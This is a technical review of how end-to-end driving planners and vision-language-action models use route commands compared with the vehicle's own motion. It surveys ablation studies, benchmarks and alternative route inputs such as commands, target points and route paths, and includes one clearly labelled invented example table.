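
The Alpamayo models match their stated side no more often than chance. The measure may somewhat underrate them, because their explanations include small movements within a lane and the endpoint also depends on the shape of the road. Over 50 metres, a bend with a radius of 500 metres shifts the endpoint by about 2.5 metres, enough to hide a small move around a truck. Different data don't explain the gap, however, since AutoVLA still matched its stated side in 66 of 74 scenes from PhysicalAI-AV.

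Even in AutoVLA, whose explanations closely match its paths, the explanation may not determine the path. Manalu and colleagues rewrote the stated decision, for example from "right" to "left", and had the model plan again from the altered text. They subtracted the change that a paraphrase produced, to allow for sensitivity to wording. On DriveLM, rewriting the decision moved AutoVLA's path by an average of 0.20 metres, compared with 0.45 metres when they deleted the text and 2.37 metres when they blanked the cameras. Alpamayo-1.5's path moved further when the decision was rewritten, by 0.64 metres, although its stated direction matched its path less closely than AutoVLA's did.

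The explanation and the path can agree because both depend on the same input. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction, and if the instruction is "left", the text and the path may each follow from it separately. The text can also repeat the instruction while the path continues the car's motion. The text is therefore weak evidence of compliance, and the tester still has to compare the path with the instruction.

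Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, found a similar separation when they asked models which objects in a scene affected the car's behaviour. Across 13 models, the correlation between correct answers and trajectory error was only −0.1, though with so few models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. In a single scene, they also gave Alpamayo-1.5 explanations that called for contradictory actions, and its path didn't change. Manalu and colleagues used a larger sample and found that the text does affect this model's path, but much less than the camera images do.

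## Finding out how far the plan depends on the vehicle's own motion

When a planner fails a command-swap test, something else is outweighing the command, and it may be the vehicle's own motion. A developer can investigate this in four ways: train a planner without cameras, change the motion input of a trained planner, retrain the planner without that input, and compare its plans on recordings with its driving in closed loop. Each method tests something different, and none alone shows whether motion is the reason a planner ignores its route.

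### Planners without cameras

The easiest check is to train a planner without any sensor data about the road. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built such a planner, now known as AD-MLP, in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*. It has three plain layers with about 283,000 parameters, and it predicts the next three seconds of driving from 21 numbers: twelve for the car's position and heading at four past moments, three for its velocity and yaw rate, three for the corresponding accelerations, and three for the command.

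Zhai and colleagues added the inputs one at a time and measured the average distance between the planned and recorded positions. The last row shows VAD, a published planner that uses cameras, ego state and a command.

| Inputs | Average error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past positions and headings | 0.97 m | 0.49% |
| The same, plus acceleration | 0.49 m | 0.30% |
| The same, plus velocity | 0.35 m | 0.23% |
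| The same, plus the command | 0.29 m | 0.19% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.14% |

AD-MLP came closer to the recorded path than VAD did. VAD had fewer collisions, but the difference was two or three samples out of 4,819.

The command lowered the average error by only 6 centimetres, even though its label came from the recorded path that the model had to predict. The label was "left" if the recorded car moved more than 2 metres to the left in the next three seconds. The command could still have mattered at junctions. If turns made up 13% of the samples and received the whole benefit, the improvement would be about 46 centimetres per turn.

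*Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023; a different Li from the first author of *PlanContext*) objected to AD-MLP's use of past positions, because these came from a human driver and a planner in use would have to produce its own. The paper's version, Ego-MLP, receives only velocity, acceleration, yaw angle and the command, and its error was 0.35 metres. A rule with no learning, which continued straight ahead at the current speed, had an error of 0.83 metres. This was still lower than the error of some camera planners without ego state, because most of nuScenes is straight driving.

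Cameras did help keep the plan on the road. Plans from UniAD, another camera planner, hit the road edge in 1.59% of cases when it also had the ego state, compared with 2.93% for Ego-MLP and 8.62% for the go-straight rule. These errors barely affect the average distance from the recorded path.

A planner can get low error from motion data without having learned a shortcut. In the preprint *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) ran hand-written planners on UniAD's camera-based perception. The best of them on nuScenes used no imitation learning and had an error of 0.43 metres, compared with 0.65 metres for UniAD's own planner. Look attributes part of its advantage to starting from the vehicle's measured speed and acceleration, which lowers this kind of error.

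A planner without cameras therefore shows how much of a benchmark's score is achievable from motion and the command alone. It can't show which inputs a planner with cameras uses, since that planner might reach the same score using its camera images. Training several versions of the baseline with different inputs is more informative. Zhai and colleagues trained one with motion but no command, but didn't train one with only the command, which would have shown how much the command reveals by itself.

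### Changing the inputs of a finished planner

To find out what a particular planner uses, Li and colleagues took the published VAD network and changed its inputs without further training.

| Change at test time | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m |
| Blank camera images | 0.46 m |
| Speed halved | 3.19 m |
| Speed multiplied by 1.5 | 3.20 m |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 m |
| Speed set to 100 m/s | 208 m |

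When given blank images, VAD detected no objects or lanes, yet its plans barely worsened. Li and colleagues conclude that ego state disproportionately influences the planner's decisions. Tang, Feng and colleagues later repeated the speed changes on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025).

The camera result supports that conclusion better than the speed results do. Setting the speed to zero produced about twice the error of halving it, and raising it by half had the same effect as halving it. A planner that used speed only to calculate how far the car would travel would behave this way. At half the speed, it would plan to cover half the distance, so its error would be proportional to the change in speed. The speed results show that speed controls the length of VAD's plans, which is a legitimate use, but not whether it also controls their direction.

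Such changes also create inputs that were absent from the network's training data. No recording combines images from a moving car with a speed of zero, and no driver in the dataset drove at 360 km/h. The network's response to an impossible input may not be a good guide to how it weighs ordinary ones. Blank images have the same drawback. VAD still plans well without a view, which shows that its other inputs are enough for most nuScenes scenes, but the cameras could still influence the plan when they work.

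A bad input can even improve a score. With the speed input set to zero, VAD's plans hit the road edge in 1.23% of cases instead of 2.47%, because a stationary car rarely leaves the road.

A milder change is more useful for testing route compliance. The tester can take the motion values from another recorded approach to a similar junction, so that each value at least resembles those in the training data, and record which road the plan takes. A plan that becomes shorter but still turns left counts as unchanged.

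### Retraining without the ego state

Retraining avoids impossible inputs because the new network learns from the start to plan without the ego state. Li and colleagues compared three planners this way. One of them, BEV-Planner, is their own simple design, which learns only from the recorded path and is not separately trained to detect objects or lanes.

| Planner | No ego state | Ego state in image processing only | Ego state there and in the planner |
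|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 1.03 m | 0.66 m | 0.46 m |
| VAD | 1.25 m | 0.72 m | 0.37 m |
| BEV-Planner | 0.55 m | 0.46 m | 0.35 m |

The middle column shows how someone repeating the experiment could remove the ego state from the planner but leave it in the system. UniAD and VAD use a module called BEVFormer to turn camera images into an overhead view, and this module also takes in the ego state. Removing the ego state from BEVFormer hardly changed object detection (average precision fell from 41.6 to 41.3), but it raised the planning errors of UniAD and VAD by more than half. A policy can also infer speed from successive images, although BEV-Planner did almost as well without earlier images (0.57 metres) as with them.

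BEV-Planner also provides some of the best evidence that a policy can learn during training to rely on the vehicle's motion instead of its cameras. With the ego state in both places, its error was 0.35 metres and its plans hit the road edge in 3.16% of cases. Ego-MLP, which has no cameras, had the same error and hit the road edge in 2.93% of cases, so BEV-Planner apparently gained almost nothing from its images. Its training error also fell much faster with the ego state than without it. This fits the earlier explanation that a network learns the motion cue first and then has little to gain from its other inputs, although that explanation was about the command and this result is about the cameras.

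Retraining a planner without the ego state shows only whether the planner needs it, given its other inputs. If the error rises, the ego state supplied something the other inputs could not replace, but that might be the physical information needed to place the waypoints. If the error stays the same, the original network may still have relied on motion, because the retrained one is a different network that has learned to use other cues.

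Blanking VAD's cameras raised its error from 0.37 to 0.46 metres when it had the ego state, but from 1.25 to 4.33 metres when it had been trained without it, so the retrained version depended heavily on camera input. For route compliance, removing the ego state may only replace one competing cue with another, since the planner can follow its lane instead of its own motion and still ignore the command.

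The same experiment shows why turns need a separate score. Without ego state, VAD's plans hit the road edge in 3.8% of cases both with and without its cameras. But removing the cameras raised the rate on turns from 9.1% to 17.6% and lowered it on straight roads from 3.1% to 1.7%, because the blind planner mostly drove cautiously straight on. (The published table swaps the turning and straight-road headings, but only the order used here matches the text and the overall averages.) Straight driving made up 87% of the samples, so the overall average did not reveal the failure on turns, which matter most for following a route.

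### How later benchmarks responded

*NAVSIM* responded to the nuScenes results by removing easy scenes, defined as those in which a car that held its speed and heading would have a PDM score above 0.8. It also removed scenes in which the human driver scored below 0.8. These removals lowered the average score for holding speed and heading from 79% to 22% and raised the human average from 91% to 95%.

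This filter leaves in some scenes where a planner can infer the maneuver from the car's own motion. For example, if a recorded car is already halfway through a left turn, holding its heading would take it off the road, so the scene stays in the benchmark. But the planner can still detect the turn from the sideways part of the car's acceleration. A network that receives only the ego state and the command scores 66.4 on NAVSIM, far above the 20.7 for constant velocity on the public leaderboard. Part of that difference must come from the command, but the score alone isn't enough to determine how much.

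Bench2Drive goes further by testing in closed loop and starting each scenario with the car standing still, so the initial motion gives no hint of what an expert would do next. AD-MLP completes none of the benchmark's 220 routes and has a driving score of 18.1.

*DriveE2E* (2025), which recreates real traffic in a simulator, suggests that this collapse depends on the variety of the driving as well as on closed-loop testing. Among the paper's baselines, AD-MLP had the worst closed-loop driving score, 29.01, with a success rate of 1%. It also had the highest open-loop error, so a recording-based test can expose a blind planner if the recordings contain enough different manoeuvres.

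A drop in performance from open loop to closed loop is hard to interpret. A kinematic shortcut would cause one, but accumulated small errors or unfamiliar simulated images could too. The comparison is most informative when both tests use the same scenes and the same metric.

### Driving from memory

In an August 2026 preprint, Löwens and colleagues separated the information a planner gets from its cameras into the permanent layout of a place and the current traffic there. They started from DrivoR, a camera planner that condenses its images into 64 vectors, proposes 64 paths and picks the one it scores highest. They stored these vectors from the training drives, along with the car's position and heading.

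At test time, their modified planner, MemoryDrivoR, receives no current images. Instead, it retrieves up to ten stored views from within 20 metres, each from a different drive. A small network compresses these views and adds the position where each was recorded, relative to the car. The views show the road, the crossings and perhaps how busy the place usually is, but they can't show a pedestrian who is crossing now or the current colour of a traffic light.

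RealEngine, one of the other benchmarks in the comparison, is a simulator with realistic images that can run the same NAVSIM scenes in open and closed loop.

| Planner | NAVSIM, PDM score | RealEngine, open loop | RealEngine, closed loop | Bench2Drive, driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego state and command only | 66.4 | – | – | – |
| DrivoR without cameras | 72.9 | 65.6 | 55.1 | 11.6 |
| DrivoR with memories | 91.1 | 87.1 | 72.3 | 34.7 |
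| DrivoR with live cameras | 93.7 | 86.6 | 88.2 | 61.0 |

On NAVSIM, memories recovered most of the performance that DrivoR lost without its cameras. Replacing the memories with a detailed map gave a score of 86.6. MemoryDrivoR mainly lost progress, because it drove more slowly where traffic was likely to be dense, which also helped it avoid collisions.

Löwens and colleagues looked at scenes in which MemoryDrivoR stopped at a crosswalk or red light that it could not have seen in its current state. In most of them, the recorded driver was already braking when the planner took over. The planner had the braking in its ego state and the crosswalk in its memory, and it continued to a stop. In scenes where MemoryDrivoR avoided a car ahead, the version with neither cameras nor memories often did about as well. Over a four-second plan, the vehicle's initial motion partly reveals the manoeuvre the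 driver has begun.

The same could happen with a turn. If the driver has slowed down and started to steer left, the ego state indicates the turn and the memory shows where the road goes. But "ego status" in this study includes the command, and the researchers never changed the command, so their results don't show whether the planner turned because of the command or the vehicle's motion.

RealEngine offers a nearly fair comparison of open and closed loop. After the first step of a closed-loop run, the planner receives the motion produced by its own plans. MemoryDrivoR's score fell by about 15 points in closed loop, while the score with live cameras rose slightly. Löwens and colleagues cite the loss of the recorded ego state as a cause. However, the test covered only 14 scenes, and the planner with live cameras could also use its view of the traffic to correct its mistakes.

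The drop on Bench2Drive has several possible causes too. Its routes are longer and require more reactions to traffic. The planner also receives only speed and a command, without the acceleration and two-dimensional velocity it has on NAVSIM. MemoryDrivoR completed 21 of the 220 routes without an infraction, including all five in which another car merges from a slip road, which a planner can complete by slowing down every time.

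A long drive from a neutral start can still be an easy test. On the nuScenes part of HUGSIM, another realistic simulator, episodes lasted up to 56 seconds, and the scores were 36.4 with live cameras, 32.2 with memories and 29.1 with neither. According to Look, every HUGSIM run starts at 1 m/s, so a planner can infer little from the initial speed. But the 87 scenarios come from only 12 routes, most of them straight, and a planner seldom has to choose a road.

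### A two-by-two test of motion and scene

Most of these studies measure distance from a recorded path or driving quality, not whether the planner follows the requested route. A planner could depend heavily on its speed and still take whichever road the passenger asks for, or it could ignore both its speed and the command. To link dependence on motion to failures to follow commands, the tester has to change both the command and the motion in the same scenes and record which road the planner takes.

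In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) have already tested policies by changing the route while keeping the recorded motion. They start from one second of motion in Waymo's data and generate other destinations that the car could reach by turning, going straight or changing lanes. The policy then drives towards each destination in closed loop, and one of their measures is whether it arrives. Failure could come from the motion, the scene or poor driving, so the test needs a second set of runs with neutral motion.

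Motion is neutral if it doesn't indicate which road the driver will take. Suppose the car in the running example is 12 metres from the junction and has slowed to 25 km/h for a left turn. The recorded motion includes hard braking and perhaps a slight rotation to the left. A neutral version could keep the speed at 25 km/h but set the acceleration and yaw rate to zero, and change the motion history to match. The tester can check the neutral version by training a small network to predict the manoeuvre from only the motion and the distance to the junction. If that network gives each road roughly equal odds, the motion is neutral enough.

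Zero speed is a poor choice because a planner may stay parked, as the parked condition in the spoken-direction tests showed. The speed also has to allow every commanded manoeuvre. If a car was recorded going straight at 40 km/h and the neutral version slows it to 20 km/h, a left turn may become physically possible, and compliance would then rise even if the planner had never used motion as a cue. Scenes in which the driver was slowing to turn and the alternative command is "straight" largely avoid this problem, since a slow car can still go straight.

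The tester then runs each scene four times, once for each combination of command (original or alternative) and motion (recorded or neutral), and calculates the share of plans that take the commanded road. The following percentages are invented.

| Invented planner | Original command, recorded motion | Alternative command, recorded motion | Original command, neutral motion | Alternative command, neutral motion |
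|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 30 | 92 | 84 |
| B | 96 | 30 | 95 | 34 |
| C | 96 | 30 | 50 | 28 |

An ordinary command-swap test uses only the recorded motion, so it would give all three planners the same result. If $A_{c,m}$ is the share for command $c$ and motion $m$, the advantage of the original command is

$$G_m = A_{\text{orig},m} - A_{\text{alt},m}.$$

When the motion becomes neutral, planner A's advantage falls from 66 points to 8 because the planner now follows most alternative commands, which its recorded motion had been overriding. Planner B's advantage only falls from 66 to 61, so something else still favours the recorded road, such as the lane, the road markings or the behaviour of other cars.

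Planner C's advantage also falls, from 66 to 22, but its compliance with alternative commands does not improve. Neutral motion has just disrupted its driving, perhaps because the combination of inputs is unfamiliar. The tester should therefore attribute the failure to motion only if compliance with alternative commands rises.

Planner B's result shows that the scene is enough to keep the planner on the recorded road, but it doesn't rule out that the motion could also do this. In the earlier example with three cues, the lane and the motion were equally reliable, and the label was less reliable than either. If the motion becomes neutral, the lane still outweighs a conflicting label, with odds of 68% to 32%. If only the lane becomes neutral, the motion outweighs the label by the same margin. A planner that followed these odds would show the same pattern as planner B, even though the motion could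 override the command as easily as the lane could.

Completely separating the effects of motion and scene also requires runs with a neutral scene, some with recorded motion and some with neutral motion. Neutral scenes are harder to make than neutral motion. In a simulator, the tester can move the car to a lane that permits every direction and remove the other traffic. For real recordings, stored views like those of Löwens and colleagues could replace the live images. This would remove clues from current traffic and signals but leave the lane and its arrows.

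Camera planners that use several past images are harder to test than those that use images from a single moment, because the past images still show the car braking after the ego state has been set to neutral. Repeating the current image removes that evidence but makes the car look parked. A simulator can instead render the approach again at a steady speed.

Small differences also take more scenes to distinguish from chance. With 200 junction approaches, planner B's rise from 30% to 34% is a net gain of eight plans. If 14 plans changed to the commanded road and 6 changed away from it, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time. Planner A's rise of 54 points would be clear with far fewer approaches.

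In a closed-loop test, the tester can make only the starting motion neutral, because the policy's plans determine the motion after that. If the policy obeys "left" on single frames with neutral motion but misses the turn when it drives the whole approach, the tester should check whether the vehicle's speed on the approach has become the misleading cue.

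## Choosing how the route enters the planner

A developer whose policy fails a command-swap test can change the form in which the route reaches the planner. The table lists the main options.

| Route input | How the planner uses it | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command as an input | The network receives it beside the images and motion | Simple to add to any network | Training may give it little weight |
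| Command as a switch | It selects one of several output branches | Each command has its own output layers | It needs a small fixed set of commands, and each branch learns from less data |
| Target point | The network receives the coordinates of a position ahead | It shows where the lane is | The planner may steer straight at it |
| Route path | The network receives a series of points along the road | It shows the shape of the turn | It needs a map and accurate positioning |
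| Turn-by-turn text | The network reads the manoeuvre, its distance and what follows | It announces turns early and can distinguish "keep left" from "turn left" | The network has to convert words into a path |
| Goal outside the network | A separate procedure picks or adjusts the plan to suit the goal | The developer sets the goal's weight | A wrong route can produce a wrong plan |

Xie and colleagues describe how a route planner derives both commands and target points from a GPS destination, while a driver can give a sentence directly. Because commands and target points usually share this source, a developer who gives the network only the command "left" has often discarded more exact information.

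### A command as an input or as a switch

Codevilla and colleagues compared the two ways of using a command in 2017. In their command-input network, separate modules process the image $i$, the speed $m$ and the command $c$, and a control module $A$ turns the combined result into steering and acceleration:

$$F(i,m,c)=A\big(\langle I(i),\,M(m),\,C(c)\rangle\big).$$

As they warned, nothing in this structure forces the network to use the output of $C$. Their branched network has no command module. It has a separate output module $A^k$ for each command, and the command decides which one runs:

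$$F(i,m,c^k)=A^k\big(\langle I(i),\,M(m)\rangle\big).$$

The branches share the layers that process the image and speed. Both networks learned from batches with equal numbers of examples for each command, so lane following did not dominate training.

| Network | Trips completed, training town | Trips completed, new town | Km between infractions, training town | Km between infractions, new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
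| No command | 20% | 26% | 5.76 | 0.89 |
| Command as an input | 78% | 52% | 3.97 | 1.30 |
| Command as a switch | 88% | 64% | 2.34 | 1.18 |

The switch did better in both towns, but only by five trips out of 50 in one and six out of 50 in the other. If the trips were independent, a combined gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten. Most of the improvement over the network without a command came from having the command at all.

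Codevilla and colleagues then trained both networks on two hours of driving with a one-fifth-scale truck and tested them on a residential route with 14 intersections. If the truck missed a turn, they rerouted it for a second attempt and counted a miss only if it failed again. Over three runs, the branched network missed no turns, needed 0.67 interventions per run and took 2 minutes 19 seconds on average. The command-input network missed 11.1% of turns, needed 2.33 interventions and took 4 minutes 13 seconds. This result also favours the switch, but it is not conclusive because 11.1% is only about five turns.

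The truck's networks received a single image and no speed, because the speed estimates were too noisy. A kinematic shortcut based on measured speed therefore can't explain the missed turns. The networks may have relied more on the view of the road than on the command, or the truck may have tried to turn and failed. Poor driving certainly caused some misses in other versions. During part of the data collection, Codevilla and colleagues disturbed the steering and recorded how the driver corrected it. A branched network trained without these corrections missed 24.4% of turns, and one trained without artificial changes to the images, such as altered brightness and blur, missed 73% in its only run.

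### What a switch can fix

A switch changes how the network learns, but it doesn't correct misleading labels. In the earlier example, the label was less reliable than the motion, so the best prediction followed the motion whenever the two disagreed. A "left" branch also trains on the mislabelled frames, so it would learn the same prediction.

Accurate labels make the switch more useful. The "left" branch is then never trained on drivers going straight through the junction, so it has no examples linking the motion cue to that response. But its training data still includes the approach, where drivers who will turn left are going straight at speed. The branch could learn that a fast car is not turning yet, and if the car never slows down, it may still drive past the turn.

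The branched design leaves less data for learning each manoeuvre. *Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation* (2019) describes it as "effectively training a separate network for each command" after the shared layers, so a branch for U-turns would have few examples to learn from. The design also can't take a target point, because it would need a branch for every possible position. A network that receives the route as an ordinary input can take coordinates or a path.

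Newer planners still use both designs. According to Hua and colleagues, TransFuser combines the command with the ego state as an input, while VAD produces a path for every command and outputs the matching one. A planner like VAD is convenient to test because one run produces the paths for all the commands. If those paths nearly coincide at a junction, the planner is not producing a different manoeuvre for each command, even though it has separate outputs.

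### What random commands did to TransFuser

Hua and colleagues reported the following results for TransFuser on NAVSIM in their April 2026 preprint.

| Command | PDM score | Plans that stay on the drivable area |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 84.0 | 92.8% |
| None | 84.4 | 93.5% |
| Random | 84.7 | 93.4% |
| Always left | 84.3 | 93.4% |
| Always right | 84.4 | 93.5% |
| Always forward | 84.2 | 93.2% |

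The interpretation of these figures depends on whether Hua and colleagues retrained TransFuser with each kind of command. They write that all the results come from "identical training parameters", which suggests that they retrained it under the same settings each time, but the phrase could also refer to one set of trained weights.

A network trained on random commands would learn to ignore them, because they contain no information about the driver's route. If Hua and colleagues retrained TransFuser this way, the table shows that a planner can do well on NAVSIM without a useful command, but not that a TransFuser trained on correct commands ignores them. Changing the commands only at test time would give more direct evidence about that network.

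Retraining seems more likely. In the *NaviHydra* tests, which changed the commands given to trained planners at junctions, TransFuser's plans left the drivable area about twice as often as on the ordinary test set. Some of that increase could be because junctions are harder even with correct commands. But if a trained TransFuser had been given "right" in every scene, its plans would probably have left the drivable area somewhat more often, and in the table they do so slightly less often.

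In a separate demonstration, Hua and colleagues also used TransFuser's published weights and changed the command only at test time. This produced the two cases described earlier, in which the planner disregarded its command at an open junction but responded to it in a roundabout. Two examples are too few to show how often the planner disregards or responds to its command.

A test-time change can alter the planner's paths without changing its score, so the tester has to compare the waypoints themselves. The first version of NavControl found 1,884 junction samples among the 12,146 scenes in NAVSIM's test set. Suppose a new command sent the planner down a different road in a fifth of those samples, and each of these 377 plans lost a tenth of its score. The average would fall by only 0.3 points on the 100-point scale, which is about the margin of error from the choice of scenes. If some of the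 new paths scored higher than the old ones, the average might not fall at all.

### A route path with turn-by-turn text

Hua and colleagues propose replacing the command with Sequential Navigation Guidance, which combines their route path with the navigation-app text described earlier. The text covers eight manoeuvres, including "keep left", "keep right" and "enter roundabout", and can add a hint, such as the need to enter a left-turn lane. They labelled NAVSIM's recordings by giving the route and the camera images to a large vision-language model, which identified the current and next manoeuvres.

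They tested several versions of the route with their own planner, SNG-VLA. The table gives its PDM scores.

| Route path | Without text | With text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 86.4 |
| 2 points, 20 m apart | 86.4 | 87.6 |
| 4 points, 10 m apart | 87.7 | 88.2 |
| 8 points, 5 m apart | 87.2 | 87.6 |

A driving command alone scored 86.1, only 0.2 more than no route input. The best combination gained 2.3 points, of which the four-point path without text provided 1.8. Adding text raised the score by 0.4 to 1.2 points at every path density. With the four-point path, it improved the collision term from 97.5 to 98.9 but barely changed compliance with the drivable area, so the gain there did not come from better cornering.

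TransFuser's score also rose with the path and text, from 84.0 to 85.5, and the share of scenes where its plans stayed on the drivable area rose from 92.8% to 94.5%. But it scored 84.7 with random commands, so the gain from useful route information may be closer to one point.

These gains do not establish that either planner follows its route. A path along the centreline shows the planner where the road goes, which helps it stay on the road even when there is only one way to go. The text also includes the duration of the current manoeuvre, which a navigation app wouldn't have because Hua and colleagues calculated it from the recorded car's future path. A stronger test would supply the path and text for another open road at the same junction and check whether the plan follows them.

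Hua and colleagues suggest that eight points did worse than four because a dense path constrains the planner too tightly, for instance when avoiding an obstacle. The scores differ by only 0.5 points, which could come from variation between training runs, but their Bench2Drive results fit the explanation. SNG-VLA completed 35.9% of all routes, more than DriveTransformer (35.0%) or VAD (15.0%), but only 11.1% of the overtaking scenarios, compared with 35.0% for DriveTransformer and 24.4% for VAD. The planners differ in many other ways, so the path may not be the reason. A developer who adds a path should still test whether the car can go around a parked vehicle.

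### Commands at forks

A command can also fail because it doesn't identify a road. *DriveVLA-W0* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025) shows a Y-shaped junction where the command is "go straight" but neither branch is straight ahead. The VLA plans a path into the fork between the two roads, which the paper blames on NAVSIM's coarse set of commands. Training the model to follow commands more closely would not have fixed this, because the command didn't specify which branch to take.

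In NavControl, Wu and colleagues classify an exit as "left" or "right" only if its heading differs from that of the route lane by more than 30 degrees. If a road divides into branches at 20 degrees to either side, both count as "straight". A test that keeps only junctions with several directions would therefore leave out this fork.

NAVSIM's rule checks whether the route lies more than 2 metres to one side at a point 20 metres ahead. It separates these branches, but late. With a 20-degree branch, the label changes about 14 metres before the fork, or 1.3 seconds at 40 km/h. Until then, the command is ambiguous because "forward" applies to both roads.

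Adding commands such as "keep left" and "keep right" would help with simple forks but would not be enough for a roundabout with five exits. A target point or a route path can identify any exit if it reaches beyond the place where the roads separate. Two points spaced 20 metres apart reach 40 metres ahead, so at 40 km/h they would identify the branch about 3.6 seconds before the fork.

In *Deep Imitative Models for Flexible Inference, Planning, and Control*, Rhinehart, McAllister and Levine (2018) make a related objection to earlier planners in the CARLA simulator. The route planner already gave those systems positions on the road, but the software reduced these positions to one of four commands. They argue that short commands suit a human giving directions, but that a fully automated car has no reason to discard the spatial detail.

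### Steering straight at the target point

Target points can cause the opposite error, in which the planner follows the route input too literally. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) trained versions of TransFuser with either a command or a target point. The target points lay in the centre of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average and up to 50. The researchers trained each version three times and tested each trained model three times on 16 routes in two towns absent from the training data.

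| Route input | Route completed | Deviations from the route per km | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 56% | 0.86 | 32 |
| Command, with shifted and rotated views | 54% | 0.99 | 35 |
| Target point | 84% | 0.00 | 39 |

A deviation is a wrong turn or straying more than 30 metres from the lane. The planner with target points never did either. Part of its advantage came from recovering after errors, which Jaeger and colleagues tested by forcing the car out of its lane. The planner aimed for the nearest target point and so returned to the lane centre. In another example, they steered the car onto the pavement. The planner with target points drove back to the road, while the one with a command got stuck.

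This happens because the recorded driver always passes through the target point. Heading towards it is therefore a good prediction in training, and the network falls back on that rule when the scene is unfamiliar. Each point then lets the car correct the steering errors built up since the last one. The command contains no information about where the lane is. The zero deviations therefore reflect both a clearer instruction and a way back to the lane.

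The same rule is dangerous when the point lies beyond a bend. Suppose the car in the running example is 10 metres from the middle of the junction, and the target point is 20 metres down the left-hand road. A straight line to the point runs 63 degrees to the left and passes about 9 metres inside the corner of the route. Jaeger and colleagues found milder versions of this error in TransFuser and TCP, another published planner. Both planners cut turns and drove into the opposing lane at night in one of the new towns. In a right turn with a distant target point, they planned paths that left the road.

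TransFuser's network is also trained to produce an overhead map of the road, and this map was fairly accurate even when the planned path didn't match it, so perception was not at fault. Jaeger and colleagues suspect the step that averages all the image features into one vector, because averaging discards each feature's location. They replaced it with a transformer decoder, which keeps the features in a grid of 64 cells so the planner can use features from specific locations.

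Route completion rose from 84% to 93%, and collisions with static objects fell from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. In CARLA, those objects stand outside the lanes, so fewer collisions mean the car kept to its lane more often. Jaeger and colleagues then added training views from a camera shifted by up to a metre and rotated by up to 5 degrees, with the waypoints adjusted to match. These collisions fell again, to 0.10 per kilometre, while route completion was 90%. The driving score rose from 39 to 43 and then to 49, but its standard deviation between training runs was 6 to 9, so the collision figures are clearer evidence.

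Codevilla and colleagues' baseline shows the extreme form of this shortcut. It was given a vector to its final destination and left the road to head straight for it. A target point 30 metres ahead limits how far the car cuts across, and closer points limit it further but give the planner less notice of a turn.

A command-swap test would not expose this error, because a planner that steers at the target point will respond to every change. The tester can instead move the point 2 metres sideways within the same road. A planner that combines the point with its view of the road should stay in its lane, while one that steers at the point will drift out. Moving the point to another road should still change the plan.

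### How much of the route to supply

Adding route points makes the planner less likely to cut a corner, but it can also reveal the path the planner is supposed to predict. In the preprint *Efficient Virtuoso*, Guillen-Perez (2025) trained a planner on Waymo's recordings to produce eight-second paths. One version received five points on the route and another received only the endpoint. He concludes that the endpoint is enough to identify the driver's intended manoeuvre, but reproducing it precisely requires several points.

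The five points came from the path the recorded driver later took, so the planner received parts of the path it had to predict. More points would reduce the error even if the planner learned nothing about following a route. For the version without a goal, Guillen-Perez blanked the goal of the trained five-point model instead of training a new one, and the unfamiliar blank input may have made that version look worse. The conclusion is plausible, but a fair test would take the points from a map.

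Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, did use a map. Their small network, PDM-Open, receives the route's centreline and the vehicle's motion, but no information about other road users. On nuPlan, adding the centreline to a version that had only the vehicle's current motion raised the open-loop score from 69 to 85. Shortening the line from 120 to 30 metres lowered the full version's score by two points. Sampling the line every 10 metres instead of every metre made no noticeable difference, which suggests that 10-metre spacing is enough to describe most roads. This agrees with Hua and colleagues' best result.

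In closed loop, however, the centreline raised PDM-Open's score only from 51 to 54. In one example, the network planned along the correct lane at first but accumulated small errors and then drove off the road. Giving a planner an accurate route path doesn't ensure that it can return to the path after a mistake.

### Applying the goal to a learned model of driving

The goal doesn't have to enter the network at all. Rhinehart and colleagues train a network on recorded driving to estimate how likely an expert would be to drive any given path, $q(s\mid\phi)$, where $s$ is the path and $\phi$ contains the lidar scan, the past positions and the state of the traffic light. The network never receives a route. When the car drives, a separate procedure searches for the path that best combines expert-like driving with reaching the goal $\mathcal G$:

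$$s^*=\arg\max_s\;\big[\log q(s\mid\phi)+\log p(\mathcal G\mid s,\phi)\big].$$

The goal term can take several forms. One requires the path to end at one of a set of waypoints. A softer one subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance between the end of the path and the waypoint. For a single waypoint at distance $d$, the penalty is $d^2/(2\varepsilon)$. The developer chooses $\varepsilon$, so the goal's influence no longer depends on how useful the command was in training.

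A simplified example shows what this changes. Suppose the car's motion makes the network consider going straight 19 times as likely as turning left, the waypoint lies at the end of the left-hand plan, and the plan for going straight ends 15 metres away from it. The left turn wins if

$$\frac{15^2}{2\varepsilon}>\ln 19\approx 2.94,$$

which means that $\varepsilon$ must be below about 38 square metres. If the lane also suggests going straight and the odds rise to 361 to 1, $\varepsilon$ must be below about 19. The kinematic shortcut is still present, because the network uses past positions to judge which paths are likely, but the developer can now give the goal enough weight to overcome it. If the network considers every left turn extremely unlikely, though, the winning path may be a poor one.

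Rhinehart and colleagues trained the model on 25 hours of CARLA driving and tested it in traffic. A trip succeeded if the car reached its destination without a collision.

| Planner | Training town | New town |
|---|---|---|
| Codevilla and colleagues' 2017 planner | 83% | 38% |
| Its 2019 successor | 92% | 66% |
| Waypoints as a network input | 17% | 36% |
| Goal outside the network, path must end at a waypoint | 92% | 84% |
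| Goal outside the network, soft penalty | 92% | 100% |

The first two planners used cameras rather than lidar, so their differences from the new method could also reflect the sensors, not just the route. The third had the same lidar and waypoints as the new method, yet it spent about 12% of its time off the road in both towns. That result favours applying the goal outside the network. However, Rhinehart and colleagues built this baseline themselves, and Jaeger and colleagues later had much more success with target points as an input, so the failure may be specific to that network.

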